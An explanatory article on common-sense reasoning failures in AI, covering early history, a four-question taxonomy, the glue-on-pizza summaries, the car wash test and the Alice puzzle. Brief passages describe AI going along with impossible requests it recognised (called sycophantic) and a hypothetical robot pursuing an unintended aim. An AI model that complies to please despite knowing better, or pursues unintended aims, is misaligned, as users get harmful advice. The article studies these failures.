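# Common-sense reasoning failures in deployed AI systems and how much they matter for safety

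## What common sense is and when a failure counts as one

Common sense is the knowledge of everyday objects, people and situations that nearly all adults share without training, along with the inferences they draw from it. AI systems have always struggled with it. Their failures are more puzzling now that AI can prove theorems and write working software, yet some systems still advise people who want to wash their car to walk to the car wash, or steer a car into floodwater that its own sensors have detected. An error counts as a common-sense failure when the system had the information it needed and ordinary people would readily have got the matter right. Such errors were a curiosity when AI mostly answered quiz questions, but they have become a safety question now that companies let AI systems drive taxis and spend money.

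Everyday knowledge has several parts. One is knowledge of physical objects. *Commonsense Reasoning and Commonsense Knowledge in Artificial Intelligence* (Davis and Marcus, 2015) gives the example that sticking a pin into a carrot makes a hole in the carrot, not the pin. Another part concerns space and time. Mozart was born before Beethoven and lived a shorter life, so Mozart died first. A third concerns cause and effect, such as the fact that spilled water makes a floor slippery (Lee, 2024, *Does AI understand common sense?*). A fourth concerns other people's aims. A waiter who finds a dead cockroach in a guest's glass of wine fetches a clean one, because the guest wants to drink the wine. Everyday knowledge also includes social rules, such as that drivers stuck in a jam do not take to the pavement, an example from Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine.

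Brachman and Levesque (2021), in *Toward a New Science of Common Sense*, define common sense as the ability to use ordinary experience effectively to achieve ordinary practical goals. They argue that people do most things by routine and turn first to common sense when something unusual interrupts the routine. A system could therefore score perfectly on a quiz of obvious facts and still lack common sense if it failed to use the right fact at the right moment.

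### From logic to text

Research on common-sense reasoning in AI begins with *Programs with Common Sense* (1959), in which John McCarthy, one of the founders of the field, proposed a program called the advice taker. It would receive facts as sentences in formal logic and deduce what followed from them. It would have common sense if it could draw a wide enough range of immediate conclusions by itself. In McCarthy's example, a man is at his desk at home, his car is also at home, and he wants to be at the airport. From sixteen premises, including that one can walk around a home and drive around a county, the program should conclude that he must walk to the car and then drive to the airport.

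In the printed discussion, the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel called the paper half-baked. His main objection was that a machine with countless millions of facts in memory would still need some way to pick out the few relevant to the problem, which McCarthy had left for another paper. The objection still applies to language models. They have the millions of facts, but in the car wash answer, which also involves a person, a car and a short walk, the model failed to use one of them.

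For decades, though, most effort went into supplying the facts. Doug Lenat started the Cyc project in 1984 to write down common sense by hand. He described it to Communications of the ACM as tens of millions of rules of thumb that people almost never state. He planned to spend ten years encoding 400 articles from a desk encyclopedia, along with everything a reader must already know to understand them. After three decades the project was still running, and the version licensed to researchers held 500,000 concepts and five million facts. Davis and Marcus, reviewing the field in 2015, could not tell what this had achieved, because nobody had published a systematic evaluation of Cyc and few worked examples of its everyday reasoning had appeared.

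Their review also attributes much of the slow progress to a long tail of situations. A few everyday situations come up constantly, but a vast number are very rare, so a system improves quickly at first and then stalls. In their example, a robot waiter must not pour wine into a glass with a cockroach in it, a situation it will seldom meet and texts seldom mention. It is also hard to decide how general a rule should be. A rule that sharp objects make holes covers pins in carrots and nails in wood, but a pin leaves no hole in water.

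Some researchers had by then begun using programs to collect facts from the web. The resulting collections were large but uneven. One program, the Never-Ending Language Learner, had gathered 89 million candidate facts by January 2015 and assigned high confidence to about two million of them. That June, its catalogue listed 9,047 amphibians and no poems. Davis and Marcus thought such methods were unlikely to suffice. They did not foresee how much further learning from text would go once developers stopped extracting facts one at a time.

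A language model, the basis of today's chatbots, is an AI system trained on large amounts of text to produce text. During training it repeatedly predicts the next fragment of a passage, and an algorithm adjusts its internal numbers to improve the predictions. If the model learns the fact about pins and carrots, it does so from the way people write about pins, carrots and holes, since nobody enters the fact directly. An agent is a language model that takes actions through tools, such as a browser, a payment system or a robot.

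This produces systems that are brilliant at one task and foolish at the next. One reason is the long tail, since people rarely write down what everyone knows. Another is that developers train models further on problems whose answers a program can check, which suits mathematics and software far better than sensible advice. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the field, argued more simply in *Face It, Self-Driving Cars Still Haven't Earned Their Stripes* (2023) that machine learning works to the extent that a new case resembles the training data. That cannot be the whole explanation, because a new theorem is not in the training data either. An earlier generation of specialist programs was uneven too, and McCarthy, in *Some Expert System Need Common Sense*, called them brittle, impressive inside their domain and hard to extend beyond it. People find the pattern baffling mainly because human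 abilities are not uneven in this way, so an adult who can prove theorems can also work out how to get a car washed.

### Four questions for sorting an incident

Many errors that look stupid are not failures of common sense, and the difference affects how to fix them. For example, a better camera won't help a system that detected an obstacle but kept driving. Four questions can distinguish most cases, though they are a working procedure and not an established standard.

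1. Did the system detect what mattered?
2. Did it have the relevant fact, as shown by asking for that fact separately?
3. Would ordinary adults agree on the right response?
4. Was it pursuing the intended aim?

The robot waiter shows how the answers sort an error. In each row the guest gets the cockroach.

| Answers | Kind of failure | What went wrong with the waiter |
|---|---|---|
| It did not detect or correctly identify what was there | Perception failure | The camera missed the insect, or the software took it for a shadow |
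| It detected what mattered but lacked the fact | Missing knowledge | Nothing in its training linked insects to spoiled drinks |
| Yes to all four | Common-sense failure | It registered the insect, could have stated that nobody wants one in a drink, and poured |
| It was pursuing some other aim | Misalignment | It had come to maximise the number of glasses served, whatever was in them |

Misalignment here means pursuing aims that developers or users did not intend, rather than failing at the aims they did intend. If adults would not agree on the right response, that disagreement alone does not place the error in any of these rows. The error may be a matter of taste or expertise. For example, a chatbot that overlooks a rare drug interaction has made a serious mistake, but most adults would have made it too.

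Detection is easy to establish for a chatbot because the conversation contains everything the model received. For a car, an investigator needs the sensor logs and has to check both whether the software registered an object and how it classified that object.

Testing whether the model has the fact takes more care. The investigator should open a fresh conversation, leave out the original problem, and ask a neutral question such as "Is glue a food ingredient?" rather than "Surely you would not put glue on food?", which suggests the answer. The investigator should repeat the question several times because a model's answers vary. Consistently correct replies show that the model has the fact and suggest that it failed to use the fact at the right time, which is the step Brachman and Levesque care about. If a system cannot answer in words, the nearest substitute is to look for other occasions when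 it acted on the same fact.

The system's aim is the hardest to establish, because a single bad output looks much the same whether the system blundered or was pursuing something else. Repeated errors that push towards the same unintended result suggest another aim, as does any sign of concealment. A system that accepts a correction and then does the job properly more likely blundered, though this is weak evidence on its own.

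### Glue on pizza

In May 2024 Google began showing AI Overviews, summaries written by a language model, above search results for everyone in the United States. Within days people were sharing a summary that recommended adding glue to pizza. Tom's Guide's *Google doubles down on AI Overviews* reported that it suggested nontoxic glue to thicken the sauce. In a company post, *AI Overviews*, Google's head of search, Liz Reid, explained that the feature was designed to show only information that top web results support, rather than answer only from what the model learned in training. She said the advice on getting cheese to stick came from sarcastic or trolling content in discussion forums. MediaPost's *Google Blames 'Data Voids' For Nonsensical Search Results* reported that some of the odd answers came from decade-old spoof comments.

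Anyone classifying an incident first has to confirm that it happened, because many of the examples from this episode were fake. The glue answer was genuine, but according to Google, widely shared screenshots about leaving dogs in cars and smoking while pregnant showed summaries that had never appeared.

Google's explanation is that the software failed to recognise a joke, which could count as a perception failure under the definition above. But an adult who took the comment as sincere would still keep the glue off the pizza, because glue is not food. On that reading, the system had all the information it needed, since the word "glue" was in the comment.

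Later events support this reading. In June a software developer, Colin McMillen, noticed that a search for how much glue to add to pizza again produced a summary recommending it. 9to5Google and Android Authority both reported that the summary was now drawing on news coverage of the original mistake. Those articles were serious reports that the advice was wrong, yet the summary repeated it as advice. The question was leading, since it assumed that glue belongs on pizza, but a person would have balked at it. *The 'Google bombing' 2000s trend is back* (Roytburg, 2024) still described the glue advice as persistent on 12 June.

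It would be surprising if a large language model in 2024 could not state that glue does not belong in food, but Google does not report having asked the model, so we can't be sure it had this fact. The model may also have had the fact but been unable to use it, if the product's design pushed it to repeat what the search results supported. That would still be a common-sense failure of the product as a whole, but the fix would be to change the design.

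The other two questions are easy to answer. Adults agree that glue doesn't belong in food, and nothing suggests that the system had any goal other than producing a helpful summary. This was therefore probably a common-sense failure, though missing knowledge can't be strictly ruled out. Google responded by limiting satire and user-written content, improving the detection of nonsensical queries and no longer showing summaries for some searches. Those steps reduce how often a bad source reaches the model, but none of the steps it listed has the model check whether the resulting advice makes sense. After the error recurred in June, 9to5Google found that summaries no longer appeared for such queries.

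### Is it one category at all?

A sceptic will say that "common sense" is a catch-all category. Misjudging a puddle and misreading a dinner guest have little in common inside a machine, so a single label hides the causes. The category also keeps changing. In 2015 Davis and Marcus could illustrate the problem with Google Translate, which produced a German sentence saying that the telephone on the desk was labouring rather than functioning. Pronoun puzzles called Winograd schemas were the standard example for years, until language models solved them. If problems are dropped from the category once they are solved, "common sense" just means whatever machines cannot do yet. Even Brachman and Levesque, who want a science of the subject, concede that nobody has adequately settled what common sense is.

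A worse possibility is that people do not share common sense. *A framework for quantifying individual and collective common sense* (Whiting and Watts, 2024) measures how far they do, using 4,407 claims that somebody had treated as self-evident or at least persuasive. According to CSSLab, Whiting and Watts's research group at the University of Pennsylvania, 2,046 people each rated fifty claims, marking whether they agreed with each one and whether they thought most others would.

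*Whiting and Watts (2024)* (Liu, 2024) describes the scoring, which combines two quantities. If *p* is the share of raters who agree with a claim, its consensus is *c* = 2|*p* − ½|, which is 0 for an even split and 1 for unanimity in either direction. Its awareness, *a*, is the share of raters who correctly predict the majority view. The claim's score is √(*ac*), so a high score requires both high consensus and high awareness. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (Nguyen, Watts and Whiting, 2025) gives an example from the same data. Of 22 people who saw "Experience is imperative to run a country", 19 agreed and 21 expected others to agree. The claim's consensus is therefore 73%, its awareness 95% and its score 83%.

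Whiting and Watts also measured how many beliefs are shared by groups of different sizes, and the results appear to weaken appeals to common sense. Only about 8% of people shared a quarter of the claims, and almost nobody shared half. These figures come from fifty selected claims, with a statistical model filling in most of the ratings. Liu notes that Whiting and Watts thought the figures were, if anything, too high.

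These results are less damaging than they sound, because sharing a whole set of beliefs is much harder than agreeing on any one of them. If nine people in ten accepted each of the fifty claims, independently of the others, only about a quarter would accept all of any particular thirteen. The mix of claims also matters, since well over a third came from aphorisms, campaign emails and news articles. One was "Eighty percent of success is showing up." Only 12 of its 21 raters agreed with it, and a robot that disagreed would not be considered defective.

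Common sense is much more widely shared for claims about the physical world. Nguyen and colleagues found that people scored facts 9.4 points higher than opinions on average, and scored claims about physical reality above claims about social life. A columnist in the Taipei Times (2024) described the shared beliefs as concrete ones, such as that gravity makes things fall and triangles have three sides. The failures involving glue on pizza and water on a road concern physical claims of this kind.

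These measurements test for common-sense failures only indirectly. Nguyen and colleagues gave 35 language models, mostly older ones, the same survey, and 25 scored below the median person. But Flan-T5-XXL, a small model even then, did about as well as a version of GPT-4. A survey score reflects whether a model agrees with people about claims, not whether it would use what it knows when answering an everyday question.

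The sceptic is right that the label does not identify a cause, and a single "common-sense error rate" covering puddles and dinner guests would mean very little. But doctors still use the word "fever", even though flu and malaria both produce one, because a fever is a reason to look for the cause. The complaint about shifting contents is weaker, because the standard is what adults readily get right, and that does not change when a machine improves. An output in which a telephone labours is still a common-sense failure even if it has become rarer, though the change in frequency is a reason to date every example.

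The survey results do matter for social questions, where an investigator's own sense of the obvious is a poor guide. Test designers have misjudged what is obvious too. Nguyen and colleagues cite audits in which new annotators disagreed with up to a quarter of the "correct" answers in common-sense benchmarks, the fixed question sets that developers use to score models. When a case depends on manners, tact or what somebody probably wanted, it is worth describing the situation to about twenty adults, without revealing what the system did, and asking what they would have done.

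## Everyday questions that language models get wrong, and why

### The car wash question

In February 2026 a short question spread across social media. Someone wants to wash their car at a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. They should drive because the car has to be at the car wash, which is not stated in the question. The short distance would be a reason to walk if they were going out for coffee, but it doesn't matter here. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that all four chat assistants in the original post recommended walking.

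Within days, Wunderlich ran a larger test, reported in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*. He put the question to 53 models through Opper, a company whose software connects customers to models from many developers. He added no instructions, but each model had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason. On a single try, 42 models said walk and 11 said drive. He then asked every model ten more times, and only five were right each time: Claude Opus 4.6, Grok-4, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small and much older model. Thirty-three were never right, and the other 15 were right some of the time. GPT-5 was right seven times out of ten, while its successors GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were never right.

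Most of the wrong answers gave reasons that would make sense for an errand that didn't require the car, such as that a short walk saves fuel and takes less time than starting the car. A stranger answer, from Claude 3.5 Haiku in Opper's published results, was "Walking will allow you to easily transport your car to the wash". Claude Opus 4.5's answer was to walk there and then drive the car through, although the car was at home. Some right answers also relied on bad reasoning. On the single try, the answer from Sonar, a model from the search company Perplexity, was to drive because walking burns calories, and producing the food to replace them pollutes more than driving 50 metres. Its answers in the ten repeats used the same argument but concluded "walk" every time.

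Results for newer models are patchy. In Opper's *I Want to Wash My Car*, a later poll of 35 models, 22 answered "walk" and 12 answered "drive". In another Opper poll, 37 of 50 answered "walk". Both polls mix old and new models, so we can't infer a trend from them. Claude Opus 4.8, which is newer than any model in the February test, answered "drive" and gave the right reason, but Opper's single-model poll records only one answer from it. The question has also become famous, so a right answer to the original wording no longer shows much. In another Opper session, Sonar Pro supported its correct answer by citing the car wash test itself and describing how models fail it.

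Variants are better evidence. In July 2026 Li and colleagues tested ten models on 100 everyday choices that each depend on an unstated condition, and the best models got nearly all of them right. Claude Opus 4.6 made essentially no mistakes of the car wash type, but only 47% of GPT-5.4's answers were correct on questions where an object has to be brought along. One such question was whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car, and on average the ten models correctly said to drive 46% of the time. So the failure had gone from some leading models by then but was still common in others.

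### Alice's brother

A model's failure on one viral question could be a fluke of phrasing. Two years earlier, *Alice in Wonderland* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2024) had addressed that problem with a puzzle whose numbers can be changed: "Alice has N brothers and M sisters. How many sisters does her brother have?"

If all the children have the same parents, the brother's sisters are Alice and her M sisters, so the answer is M + 1. The number of brothers is irrelevant. For example, if Alice has four sisters and one brother, her brother has five sisters.

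The study used four versions:

| Alice's brothers | Alice's sisters | Sisters her brother has |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 7 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 |

Anyone who can solve one row can solve them all. GPT-4 was asked each version 60 times, and it was right almost every time on the last row and almost never on the row above it. This gap persisted whether GPT-4 was told to think carefully or to give only the number. Besides the change in numbers, two of the four versions mention the sisters before the brothers, which makes it harder to tell what caused the errors. Neither change should matter to anyone who understands how the family members are related.

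*Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2026), the final version of the study, reports average accuracy across the four versions of the question. GPT-4o was right 59% of the time, Claude 3 Opus 51% and GPT-4 48%. Most other models, including Gemini Pro, Mistral Large and several generations of Llama and Qwen, scored below 40%, and Command R+ was never right. A typical wrong answer is M. In one example reproduced in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026), the model wrote that Alice's brother must have the same number of sisters as Alice, and that it had double-checked and found no mistakes.

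Nezhurina and colleagues ruled out an inability to handle family relations or small sums as the cause. They kept the first sentence of the problem and changed the question, asking how many siblings Alice has, how many brothers her sister has, and how many girls there are in total. Models that had done badly on the original question did well on all of these. The question about girls is the most informative because its answer is also M + 1 and also requires counting Alice. The models could count the girls, but they often did not treat the brother's sisters as those same girls.

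Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released a month after the puzzle became public, was right nearly every time on the original and on a version with Bob in place of Alice, but its performance collapsed on a new version with both children. Nezhurina and colleagues suspected contamination, the presence of the published puzzle in the training data. To test whether that could produce such a pattern, they trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on examples of the original puzzle. It went from almost no right answers to mostly right ones on the original and the Bob version, but still failed the version with both children. This shows that training on the puzzle can produce the pattern, though it doesn't prove that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was trained on it.

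Models that write out their reasoning before answering did better, though many still scored very differently on different versions of the puzzle. DeepSeek-R1 scored 97% on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, but 59% on a version of the Alice puzzle about friends rather than siblings. OpenAI's o3-mini and o1-preview stayed above 70%, and their scores varied only slightly between versions. These results show that a model can score high on hard mathematics and much lower on a puzzle for schoolchildren. All of these models are old now, so their scores are weak evidence of how a current model would do on the Alice puzzle.

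### Kinds of failure

Song and colleagues collected findings like these from across the research literature. They sort the failures by the kind of reasoning involved (physical, intuitive or formal) and by how they show up: as a basic weakness in how models work, a limitation in one area of application, or a lack of robustness, where an irrelevant change to the question changes the answer. For everyday purposes, their examples fall into four groups: physical errors, social errors, logical errors and sensitivity to wording. Many come from models of 2023 and 2024, so they illustrate types of error, not current error rates.

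In the physical example, models are told that a light bulb is in a house and asked whether the bulb is bigger than the house. They correctly say no. They also say no when told that the house is in the bulb, which is wrong because a container must be bigger than what it contains. In that case, either the bulb is very large or the house is a toy. The models relied on the usual sizes of houses and bulbs and ignored the statement that the house was inside the bulb.

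Models also make errors in social reasoning. Suppose a can of Pringles contains mouldy crisps, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. When asked whether she knows about the mould, models correctly say no, since nothing suggests that she has looked inside. But when asked whether she will pay for the can or report the mould, they often say she will report it. This contradicts their first answer, because she would have to know about the mould to report it.

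In the logical example, John is the father of Paul, Luke of Tom, Sam of Joe, Paul of Ben, Tom of Mark, and Joe of Max, and the question is whose grandfather John is. The answer is Ben, and finding it takes only two of the six facts: John is Paul's father, and Paul is Ben's. One model gave Ben a probability of 33%, Mark 32% and Max 31%, which is little better than picking one of the three at random.

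The reversal curse is a better-known logical failure. GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. This is a poor example of a common-sense failure in the sense used here, because the model failed to recall a fact in one direction, and most adults could not name her son either.

Wording can sway a model's answer even when the arithmetic is trivial. In one example, one person spends three, two and four hours on home maintenance and another spends five, one and three, so both spend nine hours in total. Models lean towards "more" when asked whether the second person spends more time than the first, and towards "less" when asked whether the second person spends less. These answers contradict each other, and both are wrong because the totals are equal.

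The groups overlap. The question about Alice's brother is a logic problem, but Nezhurina and colleagues exposed the failure by changing details that should not matter. The car wash question involves both a physical fact and a person's purpose. These labels describe what went wrong in an answer but don't explain why the model gave it, and researchers have proposed several explanations.

### Answering the familiar version

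A model may answer the version of a question that was most common in its training data. When people ask in writing whether to walk or drive, the answer presumably almost always depends on distance.

A 2023 experiment by Ullman, which Song and colleagues include, tests this idea. Psychologists have long tested children's understanding of false beliefs with a story about a container whose label doesn't match its contents. In the usual story, nobody can see inside. In Ullman's version, a bag labelled "chocolate" is full of popcorn, but the bag is transparent plastic, so a character named Sam can see the popcorn. GPT-3.5 gave a 95% probability that Sam believed the bag was full of chocolate, which would have been the right answer to the usual story. The house in the light bulb looks like the same mistake, and so does Claude 3.5 Sonnet's failure on the new Alice puzzle despite solving the published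 one.

But familiarity doesn't easily explain why GPT-4 could solve the puzzle for four brothers and one sister and not for one brother and four sisters, since neither version is obviously more familiar. Developers also rarely publish their training data, so outsiders usually have to guess which version of a question was common. If they can't check, they can attribute almost any mistake to some familiar question that it resembles.

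### Letting the stated number decide

A more specific proposal is that models optimise whatever quantity appears in the question and neglect unstated conditions. Li and colleagues tested this by varying the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. They used seven models with public weights, so they could read the probabilities of "walk" and "drive" directly. For comparison, they asked the same models whether to walk or drive to a coffee shop.

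Their score for a distance *d* is

*s*(*d*) = log *p*(walk) − log *p*(drive),

which is positive when the model favours walking. For the coffee shop, the score should fall as the distance grows. For the car wash it should be negative everywhere, because no distance makes walking work. If the need to bring the car settled the matter, the car wash curve would be a flat line below zero.

No model produced that line. In all seven, the car wash curve had much the same falling shape as the coffee curve, only lower:

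*s*(car wash, *d*) ≈ *s*(coffee, *d*) + δ,

where δ is a roughly constant negative number, between −2.0 and −10.1 depending on the model. The unstated condition counted for something, but it was one consideration to add to the distance, and at short range the distance usually won. Six of the seven models recommended walking to a nearby car wash and switched to driving somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. Ask one of them about a car wash 5 kilometres away and it will look perfectly sensible.

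The seventh model, GPT-OSS-120B, correctly answered "drive" at every distance because it had only a weak preference for walking to begin with. For coffee 10 metres away, its score was 0.9, or odds of about 2.5 to 1 in favour of walking. Its δ of −2.5 lowers the score to about −1.6, or roughly 5 to 1 in favour of driving. Its curve still fell with distance, as the other models' curves did. Testing it on only the original question would have suggested that it understood the problem, even though it weighed the problem in the same way as the models that failed.

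These curves are the best evidence for any of the explanations because they predict when a model will fail, not just that it will. They come from only three scenarios, and Li and colleagues made the models answer without writing out any reasoning, but other results are consistent with them. On a broader set of questions put to 14 models, accuracy rose from 70% to 84% as the distracting cue got weaker. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,145 impossible requests, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, and surrounded them with irrelevant numbers. Models failed more often when a request contained more numbers.

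This explanation is incomplete. In the same broad set, models got only 62% of questions right when something had to be present at the destination, as in the car wash question, but 82% to 93% when the hidden condition was of another sort, such as a service not offering what the person needed. Those other questions also contained tempting distances and prices, so a tempting number can't be the whole reason the car wash type is so hard. The explanation also doesn't fit the story about Mary and the crisps, which has nothing to optimise.

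Models also make the opposite mistake. Li and colleagues paired each of their 100 choices with a near-identical one in which the hidden condition no longer applied, such as one about moving a lamp instead of a couch. The ten models still chose the more laborious option in 12% to 39% of those cases, compared with 10% for human raters. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 18%, although it was almost perfect when the condition applied. Some correct answers to car wash questions may therefore come from a general tendency to be cautious.

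### Facts nobody writes down

People who describe a trip to the car wash rarely mention taking the car, so a model that learns from text might never have learned that the car has to be there. Such omissions would explain why conditions about bringing something along are the hardest for models.

Some older models probably did lack some everyday knowledge. Song and colleagues give the example of models, including one behind an earlier version of ChatGPT, that denied that flannel is more malleable than a baseball. There was no distracting number or familiar puzzle to mislead them.

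Missing knowledge doesn't seem to explain the failures on the car wash question. In one correct run, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote that the car needs to be at the car wash and must therefore be driven there. In another run with identical wording, it recommended walking because 50 metres takes less than a minute. The model must have had the relevant fact in both runs. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, found that giving Claude Sonnet 4.5 details about the user's car and where it was parked raised its success rate from 0% to only 30%, while instructions to state the task first raised it to 85%. With 20 trials per condition, the size of that gap is uncertain, but missing information would not explain why the second method worked so much better.

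Wu and colleagues tested whether several models went along with impossible requests because they lacked the relevant knowledge. They took cases in which a model had complied with such a request, removed the story, and asked about the underlying fact. Four models answered correctly more than 90% of the time. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models have the knowledge but the framing of the task suppresses it. The experiment only partly supports this conclusion, because it repeated only the cases where the model had mentioned the problem before complying, and it would have been surprising if the model had then denied the fact. The experiment doesn't show whether models also know the fact in the cases where they never mentioned the problem.

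A weaker version of the idea is still possible. A fact may appear in the training data often enough for a model to state it, but rarely alongside the decisions it bears on. For example, plenty of text says that car washes wash cars, but very little of it involves someone deciding whether to walk to one. A model trained on this data would be able to state the fact but would not reliably use it in that decision, though nobody has yet shown that this is what happens.

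### Learning without a body

Some researchers attribute these failures to how language models learn. Song and colleagues report the view that people acquire basic reasoning by acting on the world and seeing how it responds, whereas language models learn passively from text. For example, a child who has pushed a toy car around doesn't need to be told that it stays where it is left.

Lack of experience could explain the failures about sizes and materials. Song and colleagues find that models that take images as well as text still struggle with everyday physics. In one of the survey's examples, a model captioned a photograph of somebody skating on a wooden floor as a person on an ice rink. This is consistent with the view that models need experience of acting on objects, which pictures do not provide.

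Lack of physical experience is a poor explanation for the car wash answers. The five models that were right all ten times have no more physical experience than the 33 that were never right. Wu and colleagues found a similar spread, with Claude Opus 4.7 avoiding the trap in 55% of their requests and MiniMax-M2.7 in 9%. Lack of physical experience is also the same in every run, so it can't explain why a model gives a different answer when asked again. The question about Alice's family involves no physical skill. Physical experience might well make these errors rarer, but the successful models show that it isn't necessary for avoiding the car wash error.

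### Having the fact and not using it

A language model produces its answer a fragment at a time, and all the text so far affects which fragment is likely to come next. Because it doesn't first look up what it knows and then decide, it can state a fact when asked directly but ignore it when answering another question. Asked whether a car must be present to be washed, the model will probably say yes. But if the question is whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, the mention of 50 metres makes remarks about short distances likely, and the model may recommend walking without first checking that the car would be there.

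The same failure to combine facts occurs in mathematics, where it is easier to see. In an example from Song and colleagues, a triangle has a right angle at X, a side XY of length 24 and a longest side YZ of length 25. A model correctly answered that the tangent of angle Y is 7/24 and that the tangent of 90° does not exist. But when asked for the tangent of angle X, the right angle, it answered 24/7.

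That explains answers that never mention the fact, but answers that mention it and then ignore it are harder to explain. In one of Wunderlich's runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that driving might make sense if the car had to go through an automatic wash, then chose walking. In one condition of *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), 7 of 20 answers to the car wash question identified the unstated requirement, but only 2 of those 7 recommended driving. Four other answers recommended driving without identifying it.

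Wu and colleagues found this on a larger scale. GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, missed the impossibility in 29% of their requests, noticed it but complied anyway in 44%, and avoided the trap in 27%. Their headline figure, that it complied 86% of the time after recognising the trap, excludes answers in which the model spotted the problem and refused straight away. Including those answers lowers the share to about 60%. For Claude Opus 4.7, the share is about 20%.

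Wu and colleagues call this behaviour sycophantic, which suggests that the model goes along with the request to please the user. This is plausible because developers train models partly on human ratings, and raters may prefer an answer that does as they asked. But the curves in Li and colleagues' study suggest a more mundane explanation that fits equally well. If an unstated condition only shifts the odds of an answer, then stating it may shift them further but not enough to change the answer. The two explanations call for different fixes, and so far the experiments have measured only the models' answers, not the computation that produces them.

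### The objection that these are trick questions

Many people dismissed the car wash test as a trick question that would fool people too. When Wunderlich had 10,000 people choose between the same two options, only 71.5% chose drive, about the same as GPT-5. More than a quarter of people got it wrong, so the most famous example of a common-sense failure is less clear-cut than it looks.

The wording is arguably unfair as well. *The Car Wash Test*, a blog post, defends the question using the maxims of the philosopher Paul Grice, who described the assumptions that let people understand each other in conversation. If a speaker mentions nothing unusual, the listener should assume the ordinary case, in which the car is with its owner and works. But by the same reasoning, someone who asks whether to walk or drive implies that either would do, so a cooperative listener might guess that the car is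 already at the car wash. Claude Opus 4.5's advice to walk there and then drive the car through makes sense on that reading.

The objection applies more to some of the research than to the viral question. Wu and colleagues kept a request in their collection if a strong model failed on it. If the model spotted the trap, they rewrote the request to hide the trap better. They say the result exposes weaknesses and does not estimate how often models fail in ordinary use, so their 55% figure is not the chance that Claude Opus 4.7 will handle an everyday request sensibly.

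Still, the objection has limited force. An answer based on the car already being at the car wash would probably have stated that assumption, but most of the wrong answers discussed fuel and walking time instead. Poll respondents had two buttons and no time to think, and they weren't asked for reasons, so we can't tell how many of the "walk" answers were careless clicks. When Li and colleagues had trained raters judge choices similar to the car-wash question, the raters picked the workable option 96% of the time, though that figure is inflated because the same ratings were used to decide which questions to keep.

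The Alice puzzle is harder to dismiss as a trick question. Plenty of adults would probably say M at first glance, but an adult who sees that Alice counts as one of her brother's sisters will see it for any number of sisters. GPT-4, by contrast, went from nearly always right to nearly always wrong when the numbers of brothers and sisters changed.

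## Building and reading a test of common sense

A single question like the car wash problem can show that a model sometimes fails, but not how often it fails on everyday questions. Researchers use benchmarks to measure that. Ernest Davis's 2023 survey, *Benchmarks for Automated Commonsense Reasoning*, counted 139, of which 102 used text, 18 images, 12 video and 7 simulated physical environments. Davis found many of them flawed and concluded that nobody had a reliable way to measure how much common sense AI systems have.

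*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) tested eight models from Anthropic and OpenAI on 100 short questions. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, answering 80.3% correctly with extended thinking, a setting in which a model writes out intermediate reasoning before it answers. GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini tied for last with 39.7%. What the top score implies about common sense depends on how Tang chose the questions, how people would have done on them, and how much luck affected the score.

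### Choosing what to measure

No test can cover all of common sense, so a designer has to choose which part to test. *A Theoretically Grounded Benchmark for Evaluating Machine Commonsense* (2022) argues that designers assemble many question sets ad hoc, with little basis in any theory of common sense. A high score on such a set is hard to interpret, because it isn't clear what the questions have in common.

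BrainBench is more specific. Each of its 20 categories has five questions that target one kind of mistake. One category contains variants of the car wash problem, such as whether to walk or sail to a repair dock 100 metres along the shore when the boat needs repairing. In another, the tempting answer relies on something broken, as when a person whose internet is down asks whether to google the problem or call the provider. Tang drew the categories partly from failures people had already noticed, so the test covers known weak spots and leaves out most of everyday life.

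A test's name can be a poor guide to its contents. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that most people would find easy, many of them with pictures. Only 16 of the prompts are categorized as common-sense and physical reasoning, and visual perception accounts for 73% of the wrong answers. In one prompt, the model has to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. A model that miscounts them has probably failed at perception, which more common sense wouldn't fix.

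### Writing questions that nobody can guess

Winograd schemas, which Hector Levesque, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern set out as a test in 2012, were an attempt to write questions that require common sense. In the best-known one, a trophy doesn't fit in a brown suitcase because "it" is too big, and the reader has to say what "it" is. The answer is the trophy, but if "big" is changed to "small", the answer is the suitcase. The reader has to know that an object only fits inside something larger. Grammar doesn't give the answer, and word associations shouldn't either, since the two versions differ by one word.

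Good schemas are hard to write. Levesque and his co-authors gave an example of a bad one, in which some women stop taking pills because "they" were pregnant. Pills can't be pregnant, so the word "pregnant" gives the answer away. The usual collection of good schemas had only 273 questions.

WinoGrande, which Sakaguchi and colleagues released in 2019, was meant to solve both problems. Crowd workers wrote about 44,000 questions of the same type, and a program removed those that a simple statistical model could answer from word associations. People got 94% right and the best model 79%. But after training on WinoGrande, the same kind of model scored 90% on the original Winograd schemas. Practice on thousands of similar puzzles evidently accounted for much of that score, though the model may also have learned other things from them.

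HellaSwag, from the same year, tests whether a model can pick which of four endings best continues a short description, such as one of a woman trying to bathe a dog that keeps running away. Its predecessor, SWAG, had a serious flaw because a program had written the wrong endings in a recognisable style. A trained model that saw only the four endings still picked the right one about 75% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. HellaSwag repeatedly replaced wrong endings until they fooled the best models of the day, which then scored under 48%, compared with more than 95% for people.

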